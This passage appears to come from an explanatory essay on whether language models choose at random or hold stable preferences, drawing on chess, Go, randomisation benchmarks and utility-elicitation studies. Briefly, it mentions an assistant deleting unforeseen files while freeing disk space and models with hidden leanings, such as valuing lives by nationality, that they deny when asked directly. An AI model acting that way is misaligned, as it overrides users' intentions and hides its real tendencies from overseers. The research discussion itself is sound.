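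If all five had the same favourite blunder, that blunder would have a 60% probability and the low-temperature model would always play it. Zhang and colleagues think something like this held back the model with the 1500 ceiling. A player rated 1000 may play like one rated 1500 who makes extra random mistakes, but the difference between players rated 1500 and 2000 is apparently not just random mistakes. The researchers found that moves varied less in the data with higher ceilings, which fits this explanation, though they could measure this variation only in common positions, mainly in the opening and the endgame.

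They also studied 100 games played by the model with the 1000 ceiling to see where the improvement came from. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised Stockfish's estimate of the model's chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per position. It made little difference in most positions but helped a great deal in a few, as one would expect if the vote mainly prevents occasional blunders. The team stresses that removing errors this way is not evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not.

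A later test outside chess supports the explanation. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) simulated 100 experts who each knew a random 20% of the facts about a fictional world and held independently chosen false beliefs about the rest. A language model trained on their writings answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0. At temperature 1, its accuracy was close to that of a single expert. The paper notes that real people often share misconceptions, and a vote does not help when they do. Even then, a model can do better than its sources if people write mostly about what they know.

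Voting also did not make up for the limits of the original chess data. *CHSM8* (2026) reports a 200-game match between the old chess model and a newer one without the 1500 ceiling, with each always choosing its most likely legal move. The newer model won 163 games, drew 30 and lost 7. Other differences between the models may also have contributed to the gap.

Lowering the decoder's temperature was enough to make the *Transcendence* models stronger, without further training. Judging by their results, they steered towards winning more effectively at a low temperature, although they had never been rewarded for winning. The most likely move was often good because the players in the data were trying to win. Dennett and the realists would disagree about whether this makes winning the model's own aim, and changing the temperature cannot settle that.

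### Move 37

In March 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a five-game match in Seoul against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles. Hassabis (2026) recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* that AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game was so unconventional that professional commentators at first thought it was a mistake. About a hundred moves later, the stone was in exactly the right place, and AlphaGo won the game.

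Google, DeepMind's owner, put the chance of a human playing the move at 1 in 10,000. The professional player Fan Hui, quoted by Google Arts & Culture, says AlphaGo calculated this figure itself. According to Google's introductory article, *AlphaGo*, the program's networks trained on 30 million moves by human experts until they could predict the human move 57% of the time. The figure is thus a forecast of human play, like Yudkowsky's forecast of Kasparov, not the chance that AlphaGo itself would make the move.

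A machine that drew its moves from that forecast would play move 37 in about one of every 10,000 such positions. It would play a pointless move just as often if the forecast gave that move the same probability. AlphaGo also estimated how likely each candidate move was to lead to a win. The British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match* records that AlphaGo rated the move as good and calculated that no human would play it. These two judgements are better evidence of an aim than the win, since a player can win in spite of a bad move.

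Other moves in the match show how little we can learn from surprise alone. Lee's 78th move in the fourth game also had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played, and *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016) reports that commentators called it brilliant. AlphaGo replied with a mistake and lost. In the fifth game, AlphaGo's 48th move looked like a similar mistake, but AlphaGo won, and Hassabis left open whether the move was an error or a good new idea.

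Chance probably played a part in move 37. In *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, Bailey (2017) explains that AlphaGo used random draws to choose which human positions to learn from, to choose which earlier versions of itself to play against, and to simulate games when examining moves during the match. A second AlphaGo trained in the same way might never have tried moves like this one, and so never have learned their value. Even the same trained program might not have examined the move. Bailey concludes that the move was not inevitable.

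But these draws, unlike those in Yudkowsky's machine, affected which moves AlphaGo examined and how it rated them. AlphaGo then chose a move based on its prospects of winning. Someone who opens a book at random for ideas and keeps only the good ones uses chance in much the same way.

### What a smarter system leaves predictable

In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) turns Yudkowsky's opening point into a general argument about superintelligence, which he defines as a system smarter than any person.

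1. Suppose a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
2. That person could then make the same decisions.
3. The person would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence.
4. By definition no person is, so no person can accurately predict its decisions.

Yampolskiy concludes that nobody can precisely and consistently predict such a system's specific actions, even if they know its final goals.

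The argument rules out predicting every decision a smarter system makes, but not predicting many of them. Some decisions are easy to predict however smart the system is, such as a chess player's move when only one is legal. The argument also assumes that someone who can make the same decisions as the system is equally smart, which is doubtful if that person has help or extra time. A weak chess player with a copy of a program, its seed and matching hardware can predict every move by running the copy first, without getting any better at chess. Someone who needs a year to work out what the system decides in a second isn't as smart as the system either. The argument is more convincing when limited to what people can predict without help and in time to act on it.

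Yampolskiy also suggests estimating how surprising a system will be from the gap in intelligence between it and the person predicting it. The reverse inference, from surprise to intelligence, fails because Yudkowsky's machine is as surprising as Kasparov but plays worse than Yudkowsky.

Yampolskiy argues that much about AI systems remains predictable. The builders of the chess computer Deep Blue did not know which moves it would play, but they knew it would try to win. Statistical predictions can still beat guessing. Known laws of nature restrict what any system can do, so even a very smart one should not be able to turn lead into gold by ordinary chemistry. Some intermediate aims, such as collecting energy, are useful for almost any final goal. Yampolskiy quotes the example of an alien machine with superconducting cables, which we could recognise as built for a purpose without knowing what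 that purpose was.

Yampolskiy nevertheless concludes that AI can never be completely safe, partly because there are many ways to reach any desirable result and most of them do harm along the way. Yudkowsky could predict that he would arrive at the airport, but not whether the friend would run a red light. This problem is easy to miss in chess, because the rules define winning exactly and a legal move harms nobody. A user who asks an assistant to free up disk space can predict that there will be more space, but not which files will be deleted.

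Still, the argument about prediction does not show that complete safety is impossible. A weak player who cannot predict Kasparov's next move can be sure that he will not move a rook diagonally. Similarly, the user can write-protect the important files without being able to predict which of the others the assistant will delete.

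## A model told to choose at random

A guard can inspect one of four servers each night. An attacker who has watched the guard for months chooses one server to break into, and the attack fails only if the guard inspects that server. Any habit helps the attacker, so the guard has good reason to be unpredictable.

Suppose the guard inspects server i with probability p_i. An attack on that server succeeds with probability 1 − p_i. An attacker who knows the guard's habits will choose the server with the smallest p_i, and so succeeds with probability

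1 − min(p_A, p_B, p_C, p_D)

The four probabilities add up to 1, so the smallest is at most ¼, and it is exactly ¼ only if all four are equal. Equal probabilities therefore limit the attacker to a 75% success rate, and any other mix allows a higher one. If the guard inspects the servers 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the time, the attacker succeeds 90% of the time.

In game theory, a mixed strategy is a rule that gives each action a probability. Here, each server must have a ¼ chance of being inspected next, even for someone who knows every earlier inspection. A guard who always goes round in the order A, B, C, D inspects the servers equally often, but an attacker who has noticed the order succeeds every night. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) gives two examples from economics: random tax audits deter evasion, and random sales stop shoppers and rival shops from anticipating prices.

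### Gemini as the guard

In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026), Gu, De and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, gave the guard's job to three Gemini models. They named the four servers in the prompt, asked for exactly one, and explained that each should have an equal chance so that an adaptive attacker could not exploit the choice. They made 1,024 independent calls to each model, then calculated how often an attacker who knew the resulting frequencies would succeed.

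Gemini 3 Flash left its least favoured server uninspected in 96.6% of the 1,024 calls, inspecting it about 35 times. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash each left theirs uninspected in 99.9% of calls, inspecting it about once. A perfect random number generator would leave its least-picked server uninspected in about 77% of calls in a sample of this size, since one server always comes out slightly behind by chance.

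The models seem to have understood what a uniform choice is. When Gu and colleagues asked for a random digit, summaries of the models' reasoning correctly gave each digit a 1 in 10 chance. In one summary, Gemini 2.5 Pro described an internal random number generator that had just produced a 3, but the model answered 8. It had no such generator, so this is another self-report that tells us little about where the answer came from. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) similarly found that models claiming to choose at random between two options, such as "male" and "female", often favoured the same one regardless of their order.

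### Favourite numbers and positions

The models' choices were skewed in ways that depended on the wording. When asked for random numbers, they chose 7, 42 and the middle of the range too often. When Gemini models wrote multiple-choice questions, they usually made C the correct answer. The order of the options also mattered. When Gu and colleagues asked a model to choose at random from "left, right, up, down, fire", it chose "up" too often, but when they changed the list to "up, down, left, right, fire", it chose "left" and "right" too often.

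The language of the prompt can also affect how random a model's choices look. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Kimi-k2.5 spread its choices fairly evenly when asked in English for an integer from −10 to 10, but collapsed onto one answer when asked in Chinese. This is evidence against the model trying to be unpredictable, because it would have no reason to try only in English.

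People have favourite numbers too. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, cites surveys in which 28.4% of 1,770 people chose 7 when asked for a number from 0 to 9. The psychologists Kubovy and Psotka suggested that people try to give an answer that looks spontaneous, and that 7 does because it is odd, isn't a multiple of 3, and isn't at either end or in the middle of the range. A model that learned from human text might have picked up the same idea of what a random number looks like. Any single 7 is a good answer, so the bias only shows when the model is asked many times.

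### Scores on 448 random processes

*UnpredictaBench* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam et al., 2026) tested models on a much wider range of random processes. In some of its 448 problems, the model must make one draw from a named probability distribution. In others, it reads about a situation, such as an engineer inspecting six components that each have a small chance of failing, and must give one possible result. In the rest, it must give a possible output of a short program, a random shuffle of a list, or the outcome of a process such as two programs racing for the same memory.

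Each model answered each problem 100 times in separate calls, at a temperature of 1 and without reasoning first. The researchers compared these answers with 10,000 correct draws, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. The test compares the share of answers at or below each possible value with the share of correct draws at or below it, and reports the largest gap. A model fails a problem if a gap that large would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 tests. With 100 answers, that is a gap of roughly 22 percentage points, so a model asked to toss a fair coin could answer "heads" 70 times and still pass.

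| Model | Problems passed with 10 answers | With 100 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 Super 120B | 88.6% | 32.6% |
| GPT-4o | 89.0% | 23.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 85.3% | 21.7% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 79.7% | 17.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.1% | 15.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.7% | 4.7% |
| Random number generator | 100% | 100% |

These scores are poor for a lenient test. They also bear little relation to general ability, since a 2-billion-parameter model did better than GPT-5.4. Reasoning raised four models' scores by at most 3.5 points on the text and code problems.

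Newer models have the same weakness. In November 2026 Foster tested Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash on a simpler task, choosing between two letters with stated probabilities. When told to choose one letter more often than the other, for example two times in three, Haiku and Gemini chose that letter every time, and Luna chose it in all but 6 of 960 replies.

### Whether the decisions are random at all

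Since a decoder normally draws every token at random, one might expect a model's decisions to be random too, even if the probabilities are wrong. Cui and Yu (2025) tested this in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* They told a model how many of 10 coin tosses had come up heads and asked it to predict the number of heads in 100 tosses. They then simulated 10 tosses of a coin with the predicted bias, showed the model the new result, and repeated the cycle.

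If the model bases its predictions on fixed assumptions about coins, the starting number of heads should eventually stop affecting the results. Suppose instead that the model only scales up the sample it sees, so that it always predicts 30 heads in 100 tosses after seeing 3 in 10. The simulated coin then has a 30% chance of heads, and the expected number of heads in the next 10 tosses is again 3. The average across cycles stays at 3, but each cycle drifts until it reaches 0 or 10 heads and stays there. Exactly 30% of cycles must end at 10 to keep that average, so the starting number of heads determines the final odds.

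GPT-4o mini behaved almost exactly like this, at a temperature of 1. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama-3.1-70B, the starting point stopped affecting later answers, as it did for every model when the question was how long a person would live. Cui and Yu classify those cases as stochastic decisions. That inference is weaker than the one about GPT-4o mini, because the starting point would also stop mattering if a model always gave the same answer to the same count but shifted that answer towards 50. All the randomness would then come from the simulated tosses. Still, the GPT-4o mini result shows that a decoder can draw every token at random while the decision hardly varies.

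### Before and after post-training

Base models come much closer to uniform choices. Gu and colleagues turned off reasoning, asked two versions of the open model OLMo 3 7B for a random digit, and measured the probability each version gave to each digit.

| Digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10% | 6% | 8% | 13% | 14% | 12% | 10% | 12% | 9% | 6% |
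| After post-training | 1% | 0% | 1% | 69% | 4% | 8% | 0% | 15% | 0% | 0% |

Ansari calculated such probabilities exactly for 15 pairs of open models, and in every pair the version with post-training was less uniform. He measured this by total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move to make all the options equally likely. When Gemma-3-4B chose a number from 1 to 30, post-training raised the distance from 0.135 to 0.966, with practically all the probability on 17. The decoder explained little of this, since top-p sampling typically added only 0.035 to the distance.

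The difference matters in games. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) had versions of Llama 3.1 play rock-paper-scissors and hide-and-seek against a program that could read their move probabilities. In hide-and-seek, a uniformly random player would escape about 85% of the time. The 70-billion-parameter base model escaped 75.5% of the time, and Meta's post-trained version escaped 31% of the time.

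In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) traced the change through the training of OLMo 2. The average distance from the requested distribution was 0.24 for the base model, 0.32 after training on example answers, 0.41 after training on people's preferences between answers, and 0.44 after reinforcement learning. A Qwen model given further training on computer code, without instructions, sampled slightly better than before, so more training does not in itself make sampling worse.

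Abaskohi and colleagues appear to disagree, since they write that instruction tuning slightly raised the scores of three small models, but their scores by category support this for only one of them. Qwen3.5-2B, for example, passed 16.6% of the text and code problems before tuning and 13.3% after. Base models are also unreliable. They sometimes give values that are impossible under the distribution, and they had trouble with some of the uneven distributions that Jang and colleagues requested.

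The decline is probably partly because post-training usually judges answers one at a time. No single answer to "pick a random number" is wrong, so rewarding each answer separately cannot teach a model to spread its answers out. Rewards can't be the only cause, since the error had already grown after training on example answers, before any rewards were used.

### Why stating a policy does not carry it out

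Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to describe several requested distributions, and its descriptions were off by an average of only 0.03 in total variation distance. When it drew from the same distributions in separate calls, the distance was 0.52. Asked for A 70% of the time and B 30%, it always gave A. When the researchers swapped the percentages, it always gave B. The instruction evidently affected the model's answers, but it responded as if asked which option was likelier.

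In a conventional game-playing agent, the policy gives each action a probability and a separate sampler draws an action. A language model also has a sampler, but this sampler draws tokens. The probability that the guard inspects server A is then

P(A) = Σ_r P(r) · P(A | r)

where r runs over every text the model might write before its answer. To carry out the random policy, the model would need this sum to come to ¼ for each server. Writing "each server should have a 25% chance" does not set the sum to ¼. It only adds words to the context, and the network then computes the next token's probabilities in the usual way. Once the reasoning has settled on a server, P(A | r) is close to 0 or 1 and the last draw decides nothing. Which server the reasoning settles on depends on earlier draws, and the probabilities in those draws come from habits learned in training rather than from the policy the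 model has just described.

A token may not correspond to a whole action. Gu and colleagues point out that "move left" and "move right" begin with the same token, so a random draw at that token cannot choose between them.

### Repairs that fail and repairs that work

Raising the temperature flattens the probabilities, but usually not enough. In some of Jang and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o's most likely option had a logit about 14 higher than the next. For a 70/30 split between them, exp(14/T) would have to equal 70/30, which gives T ≈ 17, while OpenAI's maximum is 2. Gu and colleagues tried temperatures up to 10 on open models, which still failed the statistical tests and increasingly failed to follow the required answer format. But a moderate increase can help. Nemotron-3 Super passed 40% of the text and code problems in UnpredictaBench at a temperature of 1.2, but only 5% at 0.1.

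Changing how much a model reasons did not make its choices random either. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B answered 42 every time Gu and colleagues asked for a number from 1 to 100. Foster found that reasoning made the choices of open models more deterministic.

Showing a model its earlier choices makes the totals more even but also makes it switch too often. When Foster asked models to choose between two letters with equal probability and listed their previous choices, five of six switched letters in 80% to 99% of consecutive decisions, compared with 50% for a fair coin. If one of these models chose inspections this way, an attacker who knew the last choice could usually predict the next.

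A model can make a random choice if the prompt contains a random number. Gu and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B the number 0.639 and asked it for a random colour from a list of seven. The model divided the range from 0 to 1 into seven equal parts, one for each colour, and named the fifth, purple, because its part contained 0.639. A decoder picks tokens the same way, but here the model applied the method to the colours themselves. Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion parameters passed the test for uniform digits this way. When given a seed, models could also work through the code of a simple random number generator without running it, and Gemini 2.5 Pro got the right digit 94% of the time. But when the models picked their own seeds, they chose some seeds more often than others.

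In *String Seed of Thought*, Misaki and Akiba (2025) got around this problem by telling models to write a long random string and calculate the choice from it, for instance by adding up the character codes and taking the remainder after division by the number of options. The choice can be close to uniform even if the string is quite biased. If each character's code is odd with probability 0.7, independently of the others, the sum of n codes is even with probability ½(1 + (−0.4)^n), which is 50.005% for ten characters. With this method, two reasoning models came close to a real generator, and DeepSeek-R1 roughly broke even at rock-paper-scissors against programs designed to exploit patterns. The method fails if the model uses only the first character.

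A model can also learn to sample. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) draw a group of answers to the same prompt and give each answer x a reward of 2(q(x) − p̂(x)), where q(x) is the requested probability and p̂(x) is the share of the other answers that were x. If the prompt asks for a fair coin flip but 80% of the other answers are "heads", another "heads" scores −0.6 and a "tails" scores +0.6. Training a small Qwen model this way removed 79% of its error on most of the distributions it was trained on, but only 36% on types of distribution that were not in its training.

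The simplest remedy is a tool that returns random numbers. With one, all three of Foster's newer models matched the stated probabilities about as well as a perfect sampler would. *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026) objects that a model which needs such a tool "has merely memorized the vocabulary of probability". That may be a fair complaint about the model's abilities, but it doesn't affect whether the resulting behaviour has a purpose. For example, a guard may roll a die to choose a server as part of a plan to be unpredictable.

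### Erratic prey and varied pecks

Many animals flee in directions that are hard to predict, which biologists call protean behaviour. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2017), in *Unpredictability of escape trajectory explains predator evasion ability and microhabitat preference*, link it to how well desert rodents evade predators. *Behavioral anatomy of a hunt* describes an experiment in which people chasing targets on a screen caught the predictable ones more often.

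Other evidence gives less support to the idea that random escape helps prey. Szopa-Comley and Ioannou (2022), in *Responsive robotic prey reveal how predators adapt to predictability in escape tactics*, had fish hunt robotic prey that fled either in the same direction each time or in random directions. Random escape brought no clear benefit, because the fish adjusted their hunting. *Multiple preferred escape trajectories are explained by a geometric model* accounts for varied escapes by how the prey turns and where the predator's attack ends, so the variation need not be a tactic.

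Experiments with rewards can distinguish purposeful variation from noise. In 1985 the psychologists Suzanne Page and Allen Neuringer gave pigeons food for making eight pecks across two keys in an order that differed from their recent sequences. The birds' sequences became highly varied, but the variety fell when they received the same amount of food regardless of the order. We would expect this if unpredictability served a goal, but not if it were only noise.

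### When models choose to randomise

To be unpredictable on purpose, an agent must control how likely it is to make each choice. Language models have little of this control on their own but a great deal with a random number tool, so the remaining question is whether they use the tool when being unpredictable would help.

Foster tested this with a game for two players, Row and Column, who each choose one of two actions without seeing the other's choice. Row does better if they match and Column if they don't. Matching on "Top" pays Row k times a base prize, matching on "Bottom" pays twice the base prize, and failing to match pays the base prize. If Column plays the action that matches "Top" with probability q, Row's two actions are equally good when

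kq + (1 − q) = q + 2(1 − q)

which gives q = 1/k. So when Row's prize for "Top" rises, Column should play the matching action less often. Row should still play "Top" exactly half the time, because Column's prizes have not changed and any other mix would give Column something to exploit.

When k was 8, all six models playing as Row without a tool chose "Top" at least 95% of the time. People chose it 96% of the time in an earlier study, although professional tennis players and penalty takers come closer to the right mix. In many replies, the models calculated the correct probabilities and then argued for a single action. One reply from Gemma 4 included a statement that it should be tossing a coin, but then argued for one action "since I have to pick one".

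At equilibrium, both actions have the same expected payoff, so a model loses nothing in a single game by picking one without randomizing. A habit of picking the same action shows up only across many calls, and no call has access to the others. An opponent who has watched other copies of the model can still exploit this habit.

Foster offered the models a random number tool without telling them to use it, and their use of it varied. Claude Haiku 5.5 drew a number in nearly every game, and GPT-6 Luna did so in 85% of games with the higher prizes. An opponent who had studied their choices would have gained nothing measurable against either model. Gemini 3.8 Flash always used the tool when k was 2 and the prizes were balanced, but used it 38% of the time when k was 8. An informed opponent could have gained between about 4% and 14% against Gemini and the three open models.

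Haiku and Luna are therefore the best candidates so far for models that are unpredictable on purpose, but the evidence is incomplete, because mentioning a random number tool in the prompt also suggests that randomness might be useful. Based on the pigeon experiment, the missing comparison is to offer the same tool in a game where nobody gains by predicting the model, and see whether the model stops drawing numbers.

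## A preference question asked again and again

A researcher asks a language model whether it would rather receive a horse or a kayak. Over ten separate calls, it picks the horse seven times. The model may have a mild, stable preference for horses and give noisy answers, or it may have no preference, and the split may come from the wording, the order of the options or chance. Ten tosses of a fair coin split at least that unevenly about a third of the time. The researcher can learn more by asking about many other outcomes and checking whether the answers are consistent.

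### From choice rates to utilities

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid hitting the Earth. They described two outcomes, A and B, asked the model which it would prefer, and told it to reply with one letter. They presented each pair in both orders and, in most experiments, ran each prompt ten times at a temperature of 1.

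They then fitted a random-utility model, which gives each outcome a score that varies from one choice to the next and assumes that the higher score wins. In their version, the score of outcome x follows a bell curve with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x), independently of the other scores. The chance of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

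Suppose the model picks the horse over the kayak 70% of the time over many calls. Since Φ(0.52) ≈ 0.70, the difference between the mean utilities must be about 0.52 times the square root of the sum of the variances. If both variances are 1, the square root is 1.41 and the difference is 0.74. If both are 4, the difference is 1.48. The choice rate therefore measures how large the difference is relative to the noise.

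Testing the formula takes at least three outcomes, because some difference in means will fit any rate for a single pair. If the model also picks the kayak over a parrot 70% of the time, and all the variances are 1, the horse's mean is 1.48 above the parrot's. The formula then predicts that the model will pick the horse over the parrot 85% of the time. If it usually picks the parrot instead, no set of means will fit. With 500 outcomes there are 124,750 pairs but only 1,000 means and variances, so a good fit is not guaranteed, whereas Shah's trivial utility function is guaranteed to fit.

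### Consistency rises with capability

Across 23 models, Mazeika and colleagues found that the fitted utilities predicted unseen choices better for larger models. Larger models also more often picked the same outcome regardless of the order of the options. The researchers also measured how often preferences formed a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. A quarter of all triples would be cycles if a fair coin decided every choice, but fewer than 1% were in the largest models.

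Later experiments found similar patterns. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities for seven newer models, and the utilities predicted an average of 94.4% of unseen choices. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose which of two questions to answer, and preference cycles were rarer in more capable models (r = −0.67).

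This is good evidence that a single ranking summarises most of a capable model's forced choices, but weaker evidence about what the ranking represents. A model that only reported what most people prefer would also answer consistently, and Armstrong and Mindermann's result about inferring preferences from behaviour still applies. Mazeika and colleagues also estimated the utilities from the models' internal activity, more accurately in larger models. But the rhyming experiments showed that researchers can sometimes read information from a network that the network does not use.

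### How option order can create or hide a preference

Suppose a model has a habit of picking whichever option comes first. If d is the difference in utility between x and y, and b is the strength of the habit, a simple version of the choice model gives

P(x, when x is first) = 1/(1 + exp(−(d + b)))
P(x, when x is second) = 1/(1 + exp(−(d − b)))

The table shows four combinations.

| Preference and habit | x first | x second | Average |
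|---|---|---|---|
| No preference, no habit | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| No preference, strong habit (b = 4) | 98% | 2% | 50% |
| Mild preference, no habit (d = 0.85) | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Mild preference, strong habit | 99% | 4% | 52% |

A researcher who always lists x first will measure a 98% preference for x in the second row, even though the model has no preference. Swapping the order and averaging removes this false preference, but it also makes the mild preference in the last row look like indifference. Researchers therefore need to report the two orders separately. Even then, ten samples in each order may be too few. The model in the last row has about a 61% chance of picking the first option all 20 times, which a model with the habit and no preference might also do.

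One alternative is to estimate the habit along with the utilities, as *DIAL* (2026) does for models that judge other models' answers. This works only if the order varies enough to separate the two. If items from one group are always shown before items from another, the data can't be used to distinguish a bonus for being first from a higher utility for every item in that group.

Mazeika and colleagues interpret the habit as a way for a model to express indifference when it has to choose. GPT-4o picked A in both orders when the options were $3,000 and a car. When they raised the sum to $10,000, it picked the money in both orders, and when they lowered it to $1,000, it picked the car. They also found that averaging the two orders made the utilities fit better in a wide range of models.

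The money example shows that the habit can coexist with a sensible preference. But a constant habit would produce the same pattern without expressing anything, because the habit would decide the choice whenever d was smaller than b, and the preference would decide it whenever d was larger. The better fit doesn't settle the matter either. Averaging cancels the effect of position whatever its cause, so a utility model with no term for position will fit better afterward.

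In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, Won, Jang and Kim (2026) tested whether a 50–50 average means a model is neutral. They gave nine models 18 dilemmas, with 20 draws in each order of the options. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered B on all 20 draws in both orders, so it chose each option exactly half the time. To detect this kind of letter habit, they checked whether a model's most common letter stayed the same after the options were swapped. A model choosing at random would keep the same most common letter on about 34% of dilemmas.

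DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave the same letter in both option orders on all 18 dilemmas when its software left it little room to reason. With reasoning enabled, it did so on 22% of them, and its average score rose from 0.06 to 0.63 on a scale from 0 (an even split) to 1 (always choosing the same side). Won and colleagues do not treat the higher score as a measure of the model's true values, and the reasoning might have created a preference rather than uncovered one. But an auditor who saw only the lower score would have called the model neutral on questions where a different setting produced strong choices.

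The effect of option order varies widely. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) reports little or no order bias in GPT-4o and some in Llama 3.3 70B. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), GPT-5 mini favoured the first option by up to 15.8 percentage points with one question format and the last by up to 23.3 points with another. *CCD-Bench* (2025) found negligible order effects when 17 models chose among ten responses to cultural dilemmas, but it pooled the models' results, so opposite biases could have partly cancelled out.

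Order bias can also exaggerate how much values become more coherent with capability. If the order is random, a model that always picks the first option chooses at random with respect to content, so a quarter of its triples will be cycles. When Wang and colleagues excluded the models with strong order bias, the correlation for questions weakened to −0.60. For a second set of choices, between professional tasks, it was only −0.25, which could easily be chance. They prefer the results for all models because a cycle is incoherent whatever its cause. That is a fair point about coherence, but a model that loses its order bias can produce fewer cycles without acquiring more orderly values.

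### What a change of format does

*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) provides the main evidence against stable preferences. Khan and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, mostly at temperature zero. In the first experiment, the models answered 180 questions from international opinion surveys. The researchers reversed the order of the answer scale, or asked for the text of an answer instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often shifted the models' answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries in the human data.

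The second experiment tested for values in a hiring decision. GPT-4o rewrote cover letters into pairs that expressed opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism, with 100 pairs for each of six cultural dimensions. The models then rated the letters under different conditions.

| What changed | Smallest effect | Largest effect | Dimensions with p < 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing two letters or rating each separately | 0.025 | 0.168 | 3 of 6 |
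| A scale with 4, 5 or 6 points | 0.031 | 0.088 | 4 of 6 |
| Role of hiring manager, applicant or career coach | 0.064 | 0.367 | 3 of 6 |
| Giving reasons before the rating or giving none | 0.015 | 0.770 | 3 of 6 |

The first and last rows show the difference between two average ratings, while the middle rows show the spread among three, so the two kinds of effect are not directly comparable. The largest value, 0.770, was for long-term versus short-term orientation.

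Some of these changes are substantive. A career coach and a hiring manager might reasonably want different things from a letter, and asking for reasons gives a model more computation before it answers. The number of points on a scale should matter much less, and its largest effect was indeed the smallest. The survey experiment is harder to explain away because reversing a list of answers gives a respondent no reason to change their mind.

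Khan and colleagues also retested the claim in *Utility Engineering* that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality. They had the model compare 11 countries in pairs, using both a four-point scale that forced it to lean one way and a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle. The four-point scale produced a ranking of countries, but on the five-point scale GPT-4o chose "No preference" for every pair.

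The questionnaire may have created the ranking. Someone made to choose between two identical cups will pick one, even if they don't value it more. But forced choices may also reveal leanings that a model has learned to deny. Mazeika and colleagues note that GPT-4o may reject such a preference if asked directly, and developers have good reason to train it to do so. A hidden leaning would also explain why the forced answers form a ranking, though so would any systematic way of breaking ties.

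The two results are compatible. GPT-4o has a repeatable tendency when it must favour one country, but that tendency has no visible effect when it may decline. Neither experiment shows that the model's other preferences would disappear, or that it would trade lives at the calculated rates if it had to allocate medicine.

### Which kinds of variation count against a preference

Variation between samples of the same prompt is the weakest evidence against a preference. If a model picks the horse in 70% of one thousand calls and again in 70% of the next thousand, the rate is stable. A 70% rate rules out a strict preference for the horse in every run, but we would expect it from a weak preference with noise. Mazeika and colleagues also found that changing the temperature barely affected GPT-4o's average utilities, with correlations above 0.99.

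Variation between wordings is more serious, because more sampling does not remove it. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, separate the two by writing each answer as

answer = value implied by the best-fitting utility + persistent discrepancy + noise

Averaging over repeated calls reduces the noise but does not remove discrepancies between a model's answers to related questions. Suppose a model estimates that a user would pay at most $400 for one flight and $300 for another. Its direct estimates of how much more the first could cost before the user became indifferent should average $100. If they average $40, another thousand calls will only make the $60 discrepancy more certain. Ford and colleagues found large discrepancies of this kind in six models' valuations of flights, apartments and hotels. The models were estimating a user's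 preferences, so the result is evidence about the method of fitting utilities rather than about the models' own values.

Mazeika and colleagues translated their questions into six other languages, rephrased them, and replaced the labels A and B with others. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini remained strongly correlated across these versions. This need not contradict Khan and colleagues, because the two teams measured different things. If a new format raised every rating by 0.2, the average shift would be 0.2, but the correlation would still be perfect. The teams also asked about different outcomes. A ranking that includes both an asteroid impact and a free kayak can stay much the same even if many close pairs swap places. A model could therefore have stable priorities between very different outcomes but not between similar ones.

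If a model's answer changes during a conversation, the cause determines whether that counts against a stable preference. A model that stops choosing the horse after learning that the horse is ill has responded to a reason. The same change after irrelevant text would be evidence against a stable preference. Mazeika and colleagues tested the effect of irrelevant text by placing their questions inside long software-repair tasks and asking again at ten points, and the utilities barely changed. They did not try having a user argue with the model or keep pressing it to change its answer, which would be a harder test.

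### One ranking or several

Inconsistent choices can come from switching between consistent rankings, as well as from noise around a single one. Suppose a model follows one of three rankings in each call, with equal probability: x, y, z; y, z, x; or z, x, y. x ranks above y in two of the three, y above z in two, and z above x in two, so the combined choices form a cycle in which each preference appears 67% of the time.

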